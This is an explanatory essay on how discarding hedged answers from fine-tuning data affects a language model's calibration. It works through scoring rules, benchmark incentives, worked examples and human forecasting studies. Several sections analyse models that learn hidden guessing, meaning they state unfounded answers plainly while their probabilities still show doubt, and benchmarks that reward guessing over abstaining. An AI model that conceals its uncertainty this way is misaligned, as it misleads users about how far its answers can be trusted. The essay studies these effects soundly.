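# How discarding tentative answers from training data affects a language model's calibration and honesty about uncertainty

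## What visible guesses are, how they get discarded and how calibration is measured

A large language model produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Its developers first train it on a very large body of writing, then on a much smaller set of example answers. They curate this smaller set, which means choosing, discarding and rewriting samples before training. Curators often discard samples in which a model hedges or says that it is guessing. The main question is how this affects the trained model's calibration, the agreement between its confidence and its accuracy. A well-calibrated model's answers are right 70% of the time when it gives them with 70% confidence. Nobody appears to have tested the effect of this filtering directly by discarding naturally hedged samples, training on the rest and comparing the result with a matched control. The relevant work consists of theory,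 research on human forecasters and exam takers, and experiments that removed, penalised or added doubt in other ways.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) uses the question "What is the capital of Mauritania?" to show how the same answer can carry different degrees of certainty. "It's Nouakchott" is a plain statement, with no marker of certainty or doubt. "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott" is a visible guess, because it contains hedges, words or phrases that lower the stated certainty of a claim. "I don't know" is an abstention. A hidden guess can also read "It's Nouakchott", but it comes from a model that has almost no basis for this correct answer and might well produce "Nouadhibou" if asked again. Because the wording is identical, neither a reader nor a filter that looks only at the text can tell the hidden guess from the plain statement, and people tend to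 take plain statements as certain.

The other boundaries are also unclear. *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026) detects abstentions with a list of phrases that includes both "I don't know" and "I'm not sure", so a hedged answer that opens with "I'm not sure" could count as a refusal. *Jagged Judges* (2026) gives a judging model a definition of hedging that includes opposing arguments and caveats. A curator who used either method to filter guesses out of a dataset would also remove other kinds of answers.

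Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning may also contain expressions of doubt such as "wait, is that correct?", a habit known as epistemic verbalization. *TrigReason* (2026) compiles a list of such phrases from 960 reasoning traces that two small models wrote on competition mathematics, keeping only expressions that consistently conveyed hesitation in context. A trace can contain many of these phrases and still end in an answer stated without doubt, which may be justified if the hesitation led the model to check its work. Filtering out hesitant reasoning therefore removes examples of checking, whereas filtering out hesitant answers removes a signal to the reader.

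### How visible guesses drop out of training

A base model has only learned to predict text, and any training after that is called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers give the model prompts with example responses and train it to make those responses more probable given their prompts. The probabilities of all possible continuations add up to one, so an opening such as "I'm not sure, but" becomes less probable when the examples open some other way. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, which are scored, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. The score may come from a check against a known answer or from a reward model, which is a second model trained on human choices between responses.

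The crudest way to remove hedges from training data is to filter for particular words or phrases. In *Zephyr* (2023), Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues trained a small open chat model on 1.47 million dialogues generated by GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model would preface answers with "I don't have personal experiences" even when asked how to clean a car. They then filtered out such responses and others they considered unhelpful, and all their filters together left about 200,000 dialogues. The OpenAssistant project deleted messages containing "as a large language model" to catch volunteers who had pasted in text from ChatGPT (*OpenAssistant Conversations*, 2023). According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's developers found their data too apologetic and rebalanced the share of samples with "I'm sorry" or "I apologize", but did not ban either phrase.

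In all of these cases, curators wanted to remove boilerplate, not expressions of doubt. But a string match cannot distinguish a routine disclaimer from a warranted warning. A pattern broad enough to catch every "I don't have personal experiences" may also catch "I don't have reliable figures for that year".

Filters that use a judging model are now common, and they can be very strict. For LLM-jp-4, a Japanese model family, the developers had another model rate each response from one to five on accuracy, fluency, detail, relevance and overall quality. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) states that only samples that scored five on every criterion were kept. The criteria don't include doubt, but a hedged answer is discarded if it loses one point on any of them.

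There is good evidence that some judging models mark answers down for hedging. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) took answers that humans had already marked right or wrong, had GPT-4o add hedges without changing the content, and asked five models to grade both versions against a reference answer. On 844 correct answers, GPT-4o as judge agreed with the humans 92.7% of the time when the wording was neutral and 73.7% when it was hedged. Llama 3 8B fell from 95.0% to 47.8%, but Llama 3 70B lost only three points and GPT-4 Turbo gained two, so the penalty varies a great deal with the judge. Hedging barely affected human graders (87.3% against 87.0%, on a sample of 100). The judges date from 2023 and 2024, so these figures should not be assumed to hold for newer ones. A judge filter can also score uncertainty explicitly, as in *TCIA* (2025), where "uncertainty" is one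 of five scoring criteria.

Correctness filters don't depend on wording. In rejection sampling, the developer draws several responses to a question and keeps only those that pass a test, usually that the final answer is right. *MMFineReason* (2026), a dataset of reasoning about images and text, lost roughly 20% of its samples at this step. Such a filter still affects how much doubt remains in the data, because doubt is probably more common in responses to hard questions. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), only 421 of 1,000 reasoning traces reached a correct answer, and keeping just those disproportionately removed the long, exploratory traces on difficult problems. The model trained on all 1,000 traces scored higher than the one trained on the 421 in two mathematics contests, 50.0% to 43.3% in one and 53.3% to 33.3% in the other. However, it also had more than twice as much data, and the contests are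 so small that the first gap amounts to about two problems.

Meta had the same problem with code. A judge filter that required perfect marks for correctness and style at first lowered Llama 3's benchmark results, mainly because it removed too many challenging prompts. For the hardest prompts, the developers then revised the answers until the answers passed. Revision keeps the question in the training set, but for a hedged answer it can be worse than deletion, because changing "I think it's Nouakchott" to "It's Nouakchott" turns a visible guess into a hidden one.

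Even rewriting training responses for tone may change how often a model declines to answer. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports an experiment that trained models on responses that another model had rewritten to sound warmer while keeping their content. After training, one Llama model's refusals on about 14,000 medical questions fell from 633 to 50, while a Mistral model's refusals on a test of common misconceptions rose from 94 to 261. These counts include refusals on safety grounds, so they are only a loose proxy for admitting ignorance.

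The remaining routes are preference labels and rewards. Meta's annotators compared pairs of responses and could edit the one they preferred, and training then favoured the preferred text. If annotators prefer plain statements, hedges become rarer even though nobody decided to remove them. Rewards can have the same effect, though the direction is hard to predict. In one experiment in *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026), a small mathematics model learned from 64 traces whose sentences opened with "Wait" and then wrote the word 1.60 times per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). After reinforcement learning, it appeared twice in 2.5 million tokens. When a larger set of traces had the neutral word "Next" in the same position, only 12% of its use remained after reinforcement learning, so the loss of "Wait" doesn't show that the rewards penalised doubt. In other models, including Microsoft's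 Phi-4, further reinforcement learning made "wait" more frequent.

### Why curators discard guesses

Curators have good reasons to discard guesses. Guesses are often wrong, and a wrong answer still teaches the model the wrong thing even with "I think" in front of it. Meta gave a similar reason for testing its synthetic code, saying that incorrect solutions in the fine-tuning data could harm the model. Training on guesses could also lead to fabrication, because a guess is an example of answering without grounds, and later training may remove the hedge but leave the habit of answering.

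Hedges can also be uninformative. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, review research on how people talk about uncertainty and report that speakers and listeners use "possible" for probabilities anywhere from 17% to 89%. People hedge because they are unsure, but also to be polite to a superior or to avoid blame. Models trained on human writing learn the phrases but not necessarily when to use them. In five commercial models that Ulmer and colleagues tested, the match between expressions of certainty or doubt and correctness ranged from perfect to negative. Deleting the hedges would, if anything, help the reader where the match is negative.

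When Zhou and colleagues showed participants trivia answers from an imaginary AI agent, about nine in ten chose to look the answer up themselves if a hedge introduced it. A system that hedges every answer therefore saves people little work. But in a version of the study where hedges appeared only on wrong answers, participants made the right choice between relying on the agent and checking 97% of the time. The case for a filter depends on whether the hedges it removes had tracked errors, which can't be determined by matching phrases against a list.

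### Measuring confidence and calibration

Testing whether a filter has changed a model's calibration requires a number for the model's confidence. Token confidence comes from the probabilities the model assigns to its answer, for instance to the letters A to D in a multiple-choice test. In a variant called P(True), researchers show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is correct, and use the probability of the word "true". Stated confidence is the confidence the model expresses in its response, either as a percentage or in words that researchers convert to numbers. Researchers can also measure how often repeated samples agree. If they ask the same question twenty times and the model answers Nouakchott fourteen times, they take its confidence to be 70%. This method requires neither hedges nor access to the model's internal probabilities, so it is useful for exposing hidden guesses.

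A model's calibration error can vary widely with how its confidence is measured. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested the base version of Llama 3.1 70B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Its calibration error was 0.057 by answer probabilities, 0.027 by P(True), 0.173 by stated percentages and 0.275 by verbal ratings. A study that uses only one of these measures can miss a change in the others.

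Those figures are expected calibration errors (ECE). To compute one, sort $N$ answers into $M$ groups $B_1, \dots, B_M$ of similar confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The Brier score does without groups. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $f_i$ in each answer and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

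$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better on both measures. The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting their true probability.

Suppose a model gives ten answers. It is 90% confident in five of them and gets four right, and it is 60% confident in the other five and gets two right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.1 and 0.2, and each group holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15. For the Brier score, the first group contributes 4 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.9² = 0.85 and the second contributes 2 × 0.4² + 3 × 0.6² = 1.40. The total is 2.25, and dividing by the ten answers gives a Brier score of 0.225.

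If the model instead gives 60% confidence to each of the same ten answers, six right and four wrong, its confidence equals its accuracy and the ECE drops to zero. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. AUROC detects this by measuring the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. In the first case, there are 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in 2, so the AUROC is 17/24, or about 0.71. In the second case, every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance.

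| Confidence attached to the same ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on the first five, 60% on the rest | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 60% on all ten | 0.00 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| 95% on the first five, 85% on the rest | 0.30 | 0.313 | 0.71 |
| 90% on all ten | 0.30 | 0.330 | 0.50 |

The last two rows have the same ECE but describe quite different failures. In one, confidence is far too high but still ranks the answers as well as before, so someone who knew about the inflation could correct for it. In the other, confidence no longer ranks the answers.

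### Four possible effects of a filter

Filtering out visible guesses might make the model overconfident. Its confidence would rise by every measure, including token confidence, while its accuracy stayed the same, as in the third or fourth row.

Discarding tentative answers might instead produce hidden guessing, where the model keeps answering questions it has little basis for, in the same flat wording it uses for everything else. Its stated confidence would then look like the fourth row, but token probabilities and repeated samples would still separate the shaky answers from the solid ones. A study must measure both the wording and the probabilities to distinguish hidden guessing from overconfidence.

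The model may also abstain more often, particularly if the filter discards hedged answers and leaves "I don't know" as the only way to show doubt in the training data. Abstaining can improve calibration scores even if the model's confidence in the answers it still gives is unchanged. If the model in the first row declined the five questions on which it had 60% confidence, the ECE on the rest would be 0.10 and the Brier score 0.17, both better than before, but it would have given up two correct answers. Calibration figures therefore mean little without the share of questions that the model answered.

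The filter might also change very little. Hedges may have been rare in the data, hedged answers may have been wrong no more often than unhedged ones, or a later stage of training may outweigh what the examples taught.

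## What scoring rules predict about a filter on hedged answers

The theory of scoring rules gives some reason to expect one of these effects over another. The theory, which began with weather forecasting, describes what people will report if they know how they will be scored and want the best score. A language model in training doesn't consider its score in this way, but reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more probable, and supervised fine-tuning applies one of the classic scoring rules to every token.

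### Rules that make honesty pay

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would give forecasters at the US Weather Bureau no reason to forecast anything other than what they expected. (He called that sort of gaming "hedging", which is nearly the opposite of the word's meaning here.) The proof that his score works takes one line. Suppose a forecaster believes that an answer is right with probability $p$ and reports $q$. The squared error is $(1-q)^2$ if the answer is right and $q^2$ if it is wrong, so the expected penalty is

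$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and the squared term is zero only when $q = p$. Someone who believes 0.6 and reports 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.24. Reporting 0.9 instead adds 0.09. (Brier's own formula adds up the errors for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so his figures are twice as large.)

The logarithmic rule gives a score of $\ln q$ for a right answer and $\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one, and higher scores are better. The expected score is $p\ln q + (1-p)\ln(1-q)$. Its slope in $q$, $p/q - (1-p)/(1-q)$, is zero only at $q = p$, so reporting confidence honestly again gives the best expected score. The two rules differ most in how they treat extreme confidence. The penalty for a wrong answer at 99% confidence is 0.98 under the Brier score and 4.6 under the logarithmic rule. At 100%, the logarithmic penalty is infinite.

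Both belong to a large family, which *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) describes with a rigorous version of a result that Savage published in 1971. When higher scores are better, plotting an honest forecaster's expected score against the true probability gives a curve. A rule is strictly proper, meaning that only an honest report maximizes the expected score, when this curve bends upwards everywhere and the scores for each report $q$ come from the curve's tangent at $q$. A forecaster who believes $p$ but reports $q$ has an expected score equal to the tangent's height at $p$. The tangent lies below the curve everywhere except at $q$, and the gap at $p$ is the expected score lost by misreporting. For the Brier score, this gap is the $(q-p)^2$ in the equation above.

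Training a model to predict text uses the logarithmic rule, under which the loss at each step is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The model therefore minimizes its average loss by matching the frequencies in its data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a short argument that this should leave base models roughly calibrated. One could multiply the probabilities of all outputs above some threshold probability by a common factor and rescale the rest. If that would reduce the loss, training could still improve the model. If no factor would reduce it, the total probability that the model puts on those outputs already matches how often they occur.

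This kind of calibration doesn't prevent guessing. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated base model will get arbitrary facts wrong at a rate at least roughly equal to the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If a fifth of the birthdays in the data appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The proof holds even if the data have no errors and include many examples of "I don't know". Filtering later training data by wording doesn't fill the gaps in knowledge that the model already has.

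### Right-or-wrong marking

Most benchmarks use a cruder rule that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. Gneiting and Raftery class it as proper but not strictly proper. A forecaster does best by naming the outcome it thinks most likely, so it has no reason to lie about which one that is. But the score doesn't depend on whether the forecaster was 51% or 99% sure of that outcome.

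If the options include "I don't know", the rule discourages honesty. Abstaining always scores zero, while an answer with probability $p$ of being right scores $p$ on average, so any guess that could be right has a higher expected score than abstaining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a model asked for a birthday it doesn't know. A date picked at random has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point. Of the ten influential benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit.

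Their remedy is to charge for mistakes and to state the charge in the question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, because a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. The expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero exactly when $p > t$. A mistake costs 1 point at $t = 0.5$, 3 points at $t = 0.75$ and 9 points at $t = 0.9$. (The 2025 paper misprints the second figure as 2.) Giving a credit of $t$ for abstaining and nothing for a mistake creates the same incentives.

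Marking answers only as right or wrong can hide large differences in how often models make mistakes. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI reports that o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and declined 1%, while the newer GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined 52%. The older model is slightly more accurate, but a penalty of only 0.05 points per mistake would put the newer one ahead. With a penalty of one point per mistake, o4-mini scores −51 per hundred questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini scores −4. A model that declined every question would score zero and beat both. The two models differ in many ways besides their willingness to abstain, so the comparison shows how the scoring rule affects their ranking but is weak evidence about what made one more cautious.

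*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment that comes closer to the choice a developer faces. It tested four leading models of late 2025 with a simple safeguard, in which the model answers each question twice, independently, and abstains if the two answers disagree. On SimpleQA the safeguard reduced errors in all four models, but it also reduced accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 36% for Grok 4. A developer who went by accuracy would therefore reject it. But when one point is deducted for each mistake, the safeguard raises the average score on the same responses from 0.43 to 0.52 for Gemini and from 0.02 to 0.21 for Grok. Telling the models about the penalty made them abstain more, but not enough. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero when the penalty was 3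 or 9 points per mistake.

Kalai and colleagues note that developers use benchmark scores to choose both models and training data. The same scoring that made the safeguard look like a setback could make a filter that removed every "I don't know" look like an improvement.

A single threshold only separates answers worth giving from those that aren't. *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) averages the scheme over every threshold $t$ from 0 to 1, assuming that the model answers whenever its stated confidence $s$ is at least $t$. The average score is $s$ for a right answer and $s + \ln(1-s)$ for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected score is $s + (1-p)\ln(1-s)$, which is highest at $s = p$. The average is therefore a proper scoring rule, and it penalizes overconfidence much more than excessive caution. On SimpleQA, all twelve models tested scored below zero,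 so anyone who had used their stated confidence to decide when to accept an answer would, on average over these thresholds, have done worse than by accepting none.

These results are about abstention and apply only partly to answers marked as guesses. A benchmark that checks only the final answer gives "maybe it's Nouakchott" the same point as "It's Nouakchott". Right-or-wrong marking therefore discourages "I don't know" but neither rewards nor penalizes hedges, unless the grader marks hedged answers down, as GPT-4o did when it judged correct answers with hedges added. Kalai and colleagues leave phrases such as "I would guess" to later work.

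### If the filter acts as a reward

Now suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $W$, and hedging carries a penalty of $c$ whether or not the answer is right. A reward model biased against hedging would score answers in roughly this way. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, stating it plainly earns $p - W(1-p)$ on average, and hedging it earns $c$ less. The plain statement therefore scores higher at every probability, from a blind guess to a near-certainty, however small the penalty is.

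For hedging to pay, it has to bring some relief when the answer turns out to be wrong. If it reduces the loss on a wrong answer by $L$, it saves $L(1-p)$ on average and costs $c$, so it pays when

$$p < 1 - \frac{c}{L}.$$

With $c = 0.1$ and $L = 0.5$, the model should hedge below 80% confidence and speak plainly above it. If $c$ is as large as $L$, hedging never improves the model's expected score.

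If the model can also abstain for a score of zero, and a wrong answer loses one point ($W = 1$) with $c$ and $L$ unchanged, the best policy is to abstain below 40% confidence, hedge between 40% and 80%, and answer plainly above that. If the relief is then removed, so that a hedge loses 0.1 points and saves nothing, the best policy is to abstain below 50% and answer plainly above it. The model now declines the questions it hedged on at 40% to 50% confidence, and its visible guesses between 50% and 80% become hidden ones. If wrong answers lose no points ($W = 0$), abstaining never beats a plain answer either, and every visible guess becomes a hidden one.

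If the filter works this way, the language model will probably learn to guess without saying so, and perhaps to abstain somewhat more often. The filter doesn't push it to misjudge its own chances, and where wrong answers are penalized, it needs a good estimate of $p$ to decide whether to answer. The calculation assumes that the learner finds the best policy, which human forecasters and exam takers don't always do. It also assumes that the reward doesn't depend on stated confidence, although a developer could change that by adding a Brier term.

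### If the filter acts as selection

When hedged answers are discarded before supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on fewer hedges, or none. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (2025) points out that the dataset is fixed in advance and alone determines what training covers. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model would write hedges itself and lose points for them.

Let $p(y|x)$ be the probability of response $y$ to question $x$ in the original data, and let $k(x,y)$ be the chance that the filter keeps that response. The kept responses to $x$ then follow the distribution

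$$p_{\text{kept}}(y|x) = \frac{p(y|x)\,k(x,y)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y p(y|x)\,k(x,y),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the share of responses to $x$ that survive. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) has a general version of this, in which fine-tuning on what remains after removing unwanted samples amounts to fitting the original distribution reweighted by the filter. Because the loss is still the logarithmic rule, training still rewards honest probabilities. They are now honest about the kept data.

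The formula has different consequences within a question and across questions. Within a question, a filter that drops every hedge may change the wording without changing how often each answer appears. If the model that answers "Nouakchott" in 14 of 20 samples hedges half the time whatever city it names, the filter keeps 7 samples for Nouakchott and 3 for other cities. A model that imitated these samples perfectly would still answer "Nouakchott" 70% of the time, but its wording would no longer show any doubt.

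The outcome is different if the model hedges mainly on wrong answers. Suppose it hedges on 2 of the 14 right answers and 4 of the 6 wrong ones. The filter keeps 12 right answers and 2 wrong ones, and confidence in Nouakchott rises to 86%. That is an improvement for this question, but the model might learn to concentrate probability on its most likely answer in general, including on questions where that answer is wrong. It would then be overconfident even as measured by token confidence.

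Selection alone can also make abstentions more common. If the original responses to a hard question are 60% hedged, 30% "I don't know" and 10% plain statements, removing the hedged ones leaves 75% abstentions and 25% plain statements. A filter whose phrase list also matched "I don't know" would leave only the plain statements.

The filter changes the mix of questions in the training data. A question's share of the kept data is proportional to its original share multiplied by $Z(x)$, so questions that mostly drew hedged responses become rare. If every response to a question was hedged, the question disappears, and the model's behaviour on similar questions depends on how it generalises from the rest. In reinforcement learning, the hard questions would stay in the set, and training would act directly on the model's responses to them.

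*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), building on work by Qin and Springenberg, proves that fine-tuning on filtered samples maximises a lower bound on a reinforcement-learning objective in which a response earns 1 if it passes the filter and 0 otherwise. In the proof, the expected reward is an average over the original samples, each weighted by the ratio $u$ of its new probability to its old one. The bound then follows from the inequality $u \ge 1 + \ln u$. The two sides are equal only at $u = 1$, so the bound is tight while the model still resembles the source of its data and loosens as the model diverges from it.

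The difference also shrinks if a developer repeatedly samples from the fine-tuned model, filters the responses and retrains, because even a mild filter then ends up producing a policy close to the one a reward would produce. Suppose half the responses are hedged and the filter keeps every plain response but only half of the hedged ones. If the model imitates the kept data exactly each time, hedged responses fall to a third of the total after one round, a fifth after two and a ninth after three.

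### A worked example with 1,000 questions

Some invented numbers show how the change in the mix can affect calibration. A model answers 1,000 questions, divided into easy, medium and hard groups. It hedges more often in the harder groups, but within each group its hedged answers are right exactly as often as its plain ones. The filter discards every hedged answer. All figures are expected values, so some counts include half an answer.

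| Group | Questions | Right | Hedged | Kept by the filter | Right among the kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 400 | 95% | 5% | 380 | 361 |
| Middling | 300 | 60% | 50% | 150 | 90 |
| Hard | 300 | 15% | 90% | 30 | 4.5 |
| All | 1,000 | 60.5% | 44% | 560 | 455.5 |

The filter raises the share of correct answers from 60.5% to 81% and cuts the share of hard questions from 30% to about 5%. By the usual standards of data quality, it has worked very well.

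Now assume that readers take a plain statement to be 90% certain and a hedged one 40% certain. On the kept data, plain wording overstates accuracy by only about 9 percentage points, so a developer who checked the model's tone against its training set would find little wrong. But users will still ask hard questions at the original rate.

After fine-tuning, the model might hedge as before, answer everything without hedging, or decline the hard questions and answer the others without hedging. In each case, we assume that training hasn't changed which answers it would get right.

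| Behaviour after training | Answered | Right among answers | ECE | Brier score | Points if a mistake costs 0 | Points if a mistake costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges as before | 1,000 | 60.5% | 0.08 | 0.19 | 605 | −580 |
| Answers everything plainly | 1,000 | 60.5% | 0.30 | 0.33 | 605 | −580 |
| Declines the hard group | 700 | 80% | 0.10 | 0.17 | 560 | 140 |

If the model answers everything plainly, its Brier score worsens from 0.19 to 0.33. AUROC, computed from the confidence that readers infer, falls from 0.74 to 0.50 because readers can no longer use the wording to tell right answers from wrong ones. Both points columns stay the same, since they count only right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and so give hedged and plain answers the same marks. If the model's token probabilities are as informative as before, the model is doing hidden guessing, because its wording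 leaves out uncertainty that the probabilities still reflect.

The model that declines the hard group has the best Brier score only because it answered fewer questions. On the same 700 questions, the model that hedges as before also scores about 0.17. Abstaining avoids 255 wrong answers but gives up 45 right ones. If each right answer earns one point, abstaining scores better when the penalty for a wrong answer is above 45/255, or about 0.18 points. It scores worse with no penalty and much better with a penalty of 3 points.

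### Which assumptions drive the result

Part of the damage comes from readers trusting plain statements too much, which they can learn not to do. If they came to treat every answer from the all-plain model as 60.5% certain, its Brier score would improve from 0.33 to 0.24, the best it could reach. This is the $p(1-p)$ of the first equation with $p = 0.605$. Readers who had learned the true accuracy of the original model's plain and hedged answers would reach 0.18. So removing the hedges worsens the score even for the best-informed readers, though by less than half the original amount.

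The example also holds accuracy fixed, although curators filter data in the hope of raising it. If the model stated every answer without hedging and each was taken as 90% certain, it would have to get about 78% of the questions right, up from 60.5%, to return to a Brier score of 0.19. A filter might achieve some of that gain by removing false answers from the training data, but a gain of 17 points seems unlikely on questions whose answers the model doesn't know.

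The hedges in the example are informative because the model hedges most where it is most often wrong. If it instead hedged 44% of its answers in every group, the kept data would be 60.5% correct, the same as the full set, and hard questions would still make up 30% of it. The original model's Brier score would be 0.31, and removing all its hedges would raise it to 0.33. The filter therefore changes very little when hedges are uninformative. If the model also hedged more often on its wrong answers within each group, which the example rules out, the all-plain model's Brier score would worsen by more than the table shows.

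The most important assumption is that the model carries the plain style over to hard questions, which account for nearly all of the worsening (135 parts out of 136.5). If the model stopped hedging on easy and middling questions but still hedged 90% of its answers to hard ones, its Brier score would be 0.191, compared with 0.190 before the filter. Only 30 of the 560 training samples are hard questions, so the model has few direct examples of how to answer them. All 30 are answered plainly, which favours the plain style, but a model that had learned to connect doubt with difficulty during earlier training might keep hedging on hard questions.

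## Forecasters and exam takers who are penalised for doubt

The calculations so far assumed a learner that responds optimally to whatever rule scores it. People work under similar rules in weather offices, forecasting contests, financial markets and exam halls, and studies of them show how closely their behaviour follows the incentives. These studies are also relevant to the difference between overconfidence and hidden guessing, because someone who stops expressing doubt may no longer feel it, or may still feel it but not report it.

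### Rain forecasts

The US National Weather Service has included a probability of rain in its public forecasts nationwide since 1965. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded from operational and experimental programmes that forecasters could state such probabilities with good calibration, which meteorologists call reliability.

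Forecasts from The Weather Channel, a commercial broadcaster, were less well calibrated at some probabilities. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, compared 169,163 of its forecasts with rainfall at 42 places over 14 months. Its near-term forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated. But it gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day 4,930 times, and rain fell in only 5.5% of those cases. The forecasters had good reason to be nearly certain that the day would be dry, but they published a less certain forecast.

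Bickel and Kim trace this bias partly to software. The forecasters changed a description, such as "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and a program adjusted the numbers to fit, so they didn't set the probability themselves. The program seems to have treated all probabilities below 30% as about equally dry. The best-known miscalibration in these data may therefore come more from the software than from anyone's wish to sound sure or unsure.

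A second oddity is that the company deliberately avoided forecasting a 50% chance of rain. Among its forecasts for eight days ahead, 4,082 out of 16,815 gave a 60% chance and only 95 gave 50%. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, report that the company believed users would take 50% for a lack of knowledge. But rain fell in only about a fifth of the forecast periods, so a 50% forecast would have meant that rain was much more likely than usual.

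This is the closest human parallel to filtering out visible guesses, since a publisher removed the one number that looked like a guess. The effect of removing it is hard to isolate because the eight-day forecasts, which came from computer models that human forecasters rarely corrected, were also poor in other ways. Using them at face value gave a Brier score 12% worse than always forecasting the average frequency of rain. Bickel and colleagues judge that avoiding 50% made the forecasts worse, but nobody has compared the published forecasts with what the same models would have produced without the policy.

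Their larger dataset, almost 13 million forecasts from three providers between 2008 and 2010, also shows a more mixed record for the Weather Service. Its forecasts were more skilful than the Weather Channel's. In the cooler half of the year, its one-day-ahead forecasts improved on the average-frequency forecast by 47%, compared with 42% for the Weather Channel's. But most of its probabilities fell outside the range that the authors counted as calibrated, which was narrow because there were so many forecasts. Its probabilities were also too low on average. In the warmer months, its mean forecast three days ahead was 16%, but rain fell 22% of the time.

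Some of that gap may come from the way the Weather Service displayed its forecasts. Its website showed no figure for a 0% chance and seldom showed 10%. Bickel and colleagues counted each blank as 0%, as they thought most users would. If a forecaster believed 10% and the page showed nothing, a reader saw more certainty than the forecaster had. An earlier comparison, *Verification of Public Weather Forecasts Available Via the Media* (Brooks, Witt and Eilts, 1997), covered about a year of forecasts for Oklahoma City and found no clear "best" source among the Weather Service and the local media. The weather evidence suggests that people can give well-calibrated probabilities, and that rules about what to publish can make the published probabilities less well calibrated without changing what forecasters believe.

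### Contests with one prize

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. When a contest rewards only first place, honest reporting is no longer the best strategy, even if the organisers rank the entries with a proper rule.

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two forecasters and one event. Here the forecasters are called Ann and Ben, and the event is rain. Ann believes the chance of rain is 80%, Ben believes it is 90%, and the forecaster with the lower Brier penalty wins. Ben reports 90%, so his penalty is 0.01 if it rains and 0.81 if it doesn't. Given her own beliefs, Ann's position is as follows.

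| Ann's report | Penalty if it rains | Penalty if it stays dry | Expected penalty | Chance of beating Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 20% |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.1825 | 80% |

If Ann is honest, she wins only when it stays dry. Exaggerating slightly worsens her expected penalty but quadruples her chance of winning the prize. Ben can do the same calculation and report 99%, and the escalation stops only when both report 100%, even though their real estimates differ by ten points and both think it might stay dry. If a coin toss settles ties, each then wins half the time. Neither gains by backing down, because whoever did would win only if it stayed dry.

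Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) show in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* that forecasters who care partly about their score and partly about beating a rival should typically push their reports towards zero or one. People whose beliefs are well calibrated can therefore look overconfident. The paper also shows that a decision maker who adjusts appropriately for the exaggeration can still be well calibrated. This works as long as different beliefs lead to different reports, so if Ann and Ben both report 100%, no adjustment can recover which of them had more doubt.

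Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball results, held on the data-science competition site Kaggle. Witkowski and colleagues report that he modelled both the games and the entries his competitors were likely to submit, then searched for the submission with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

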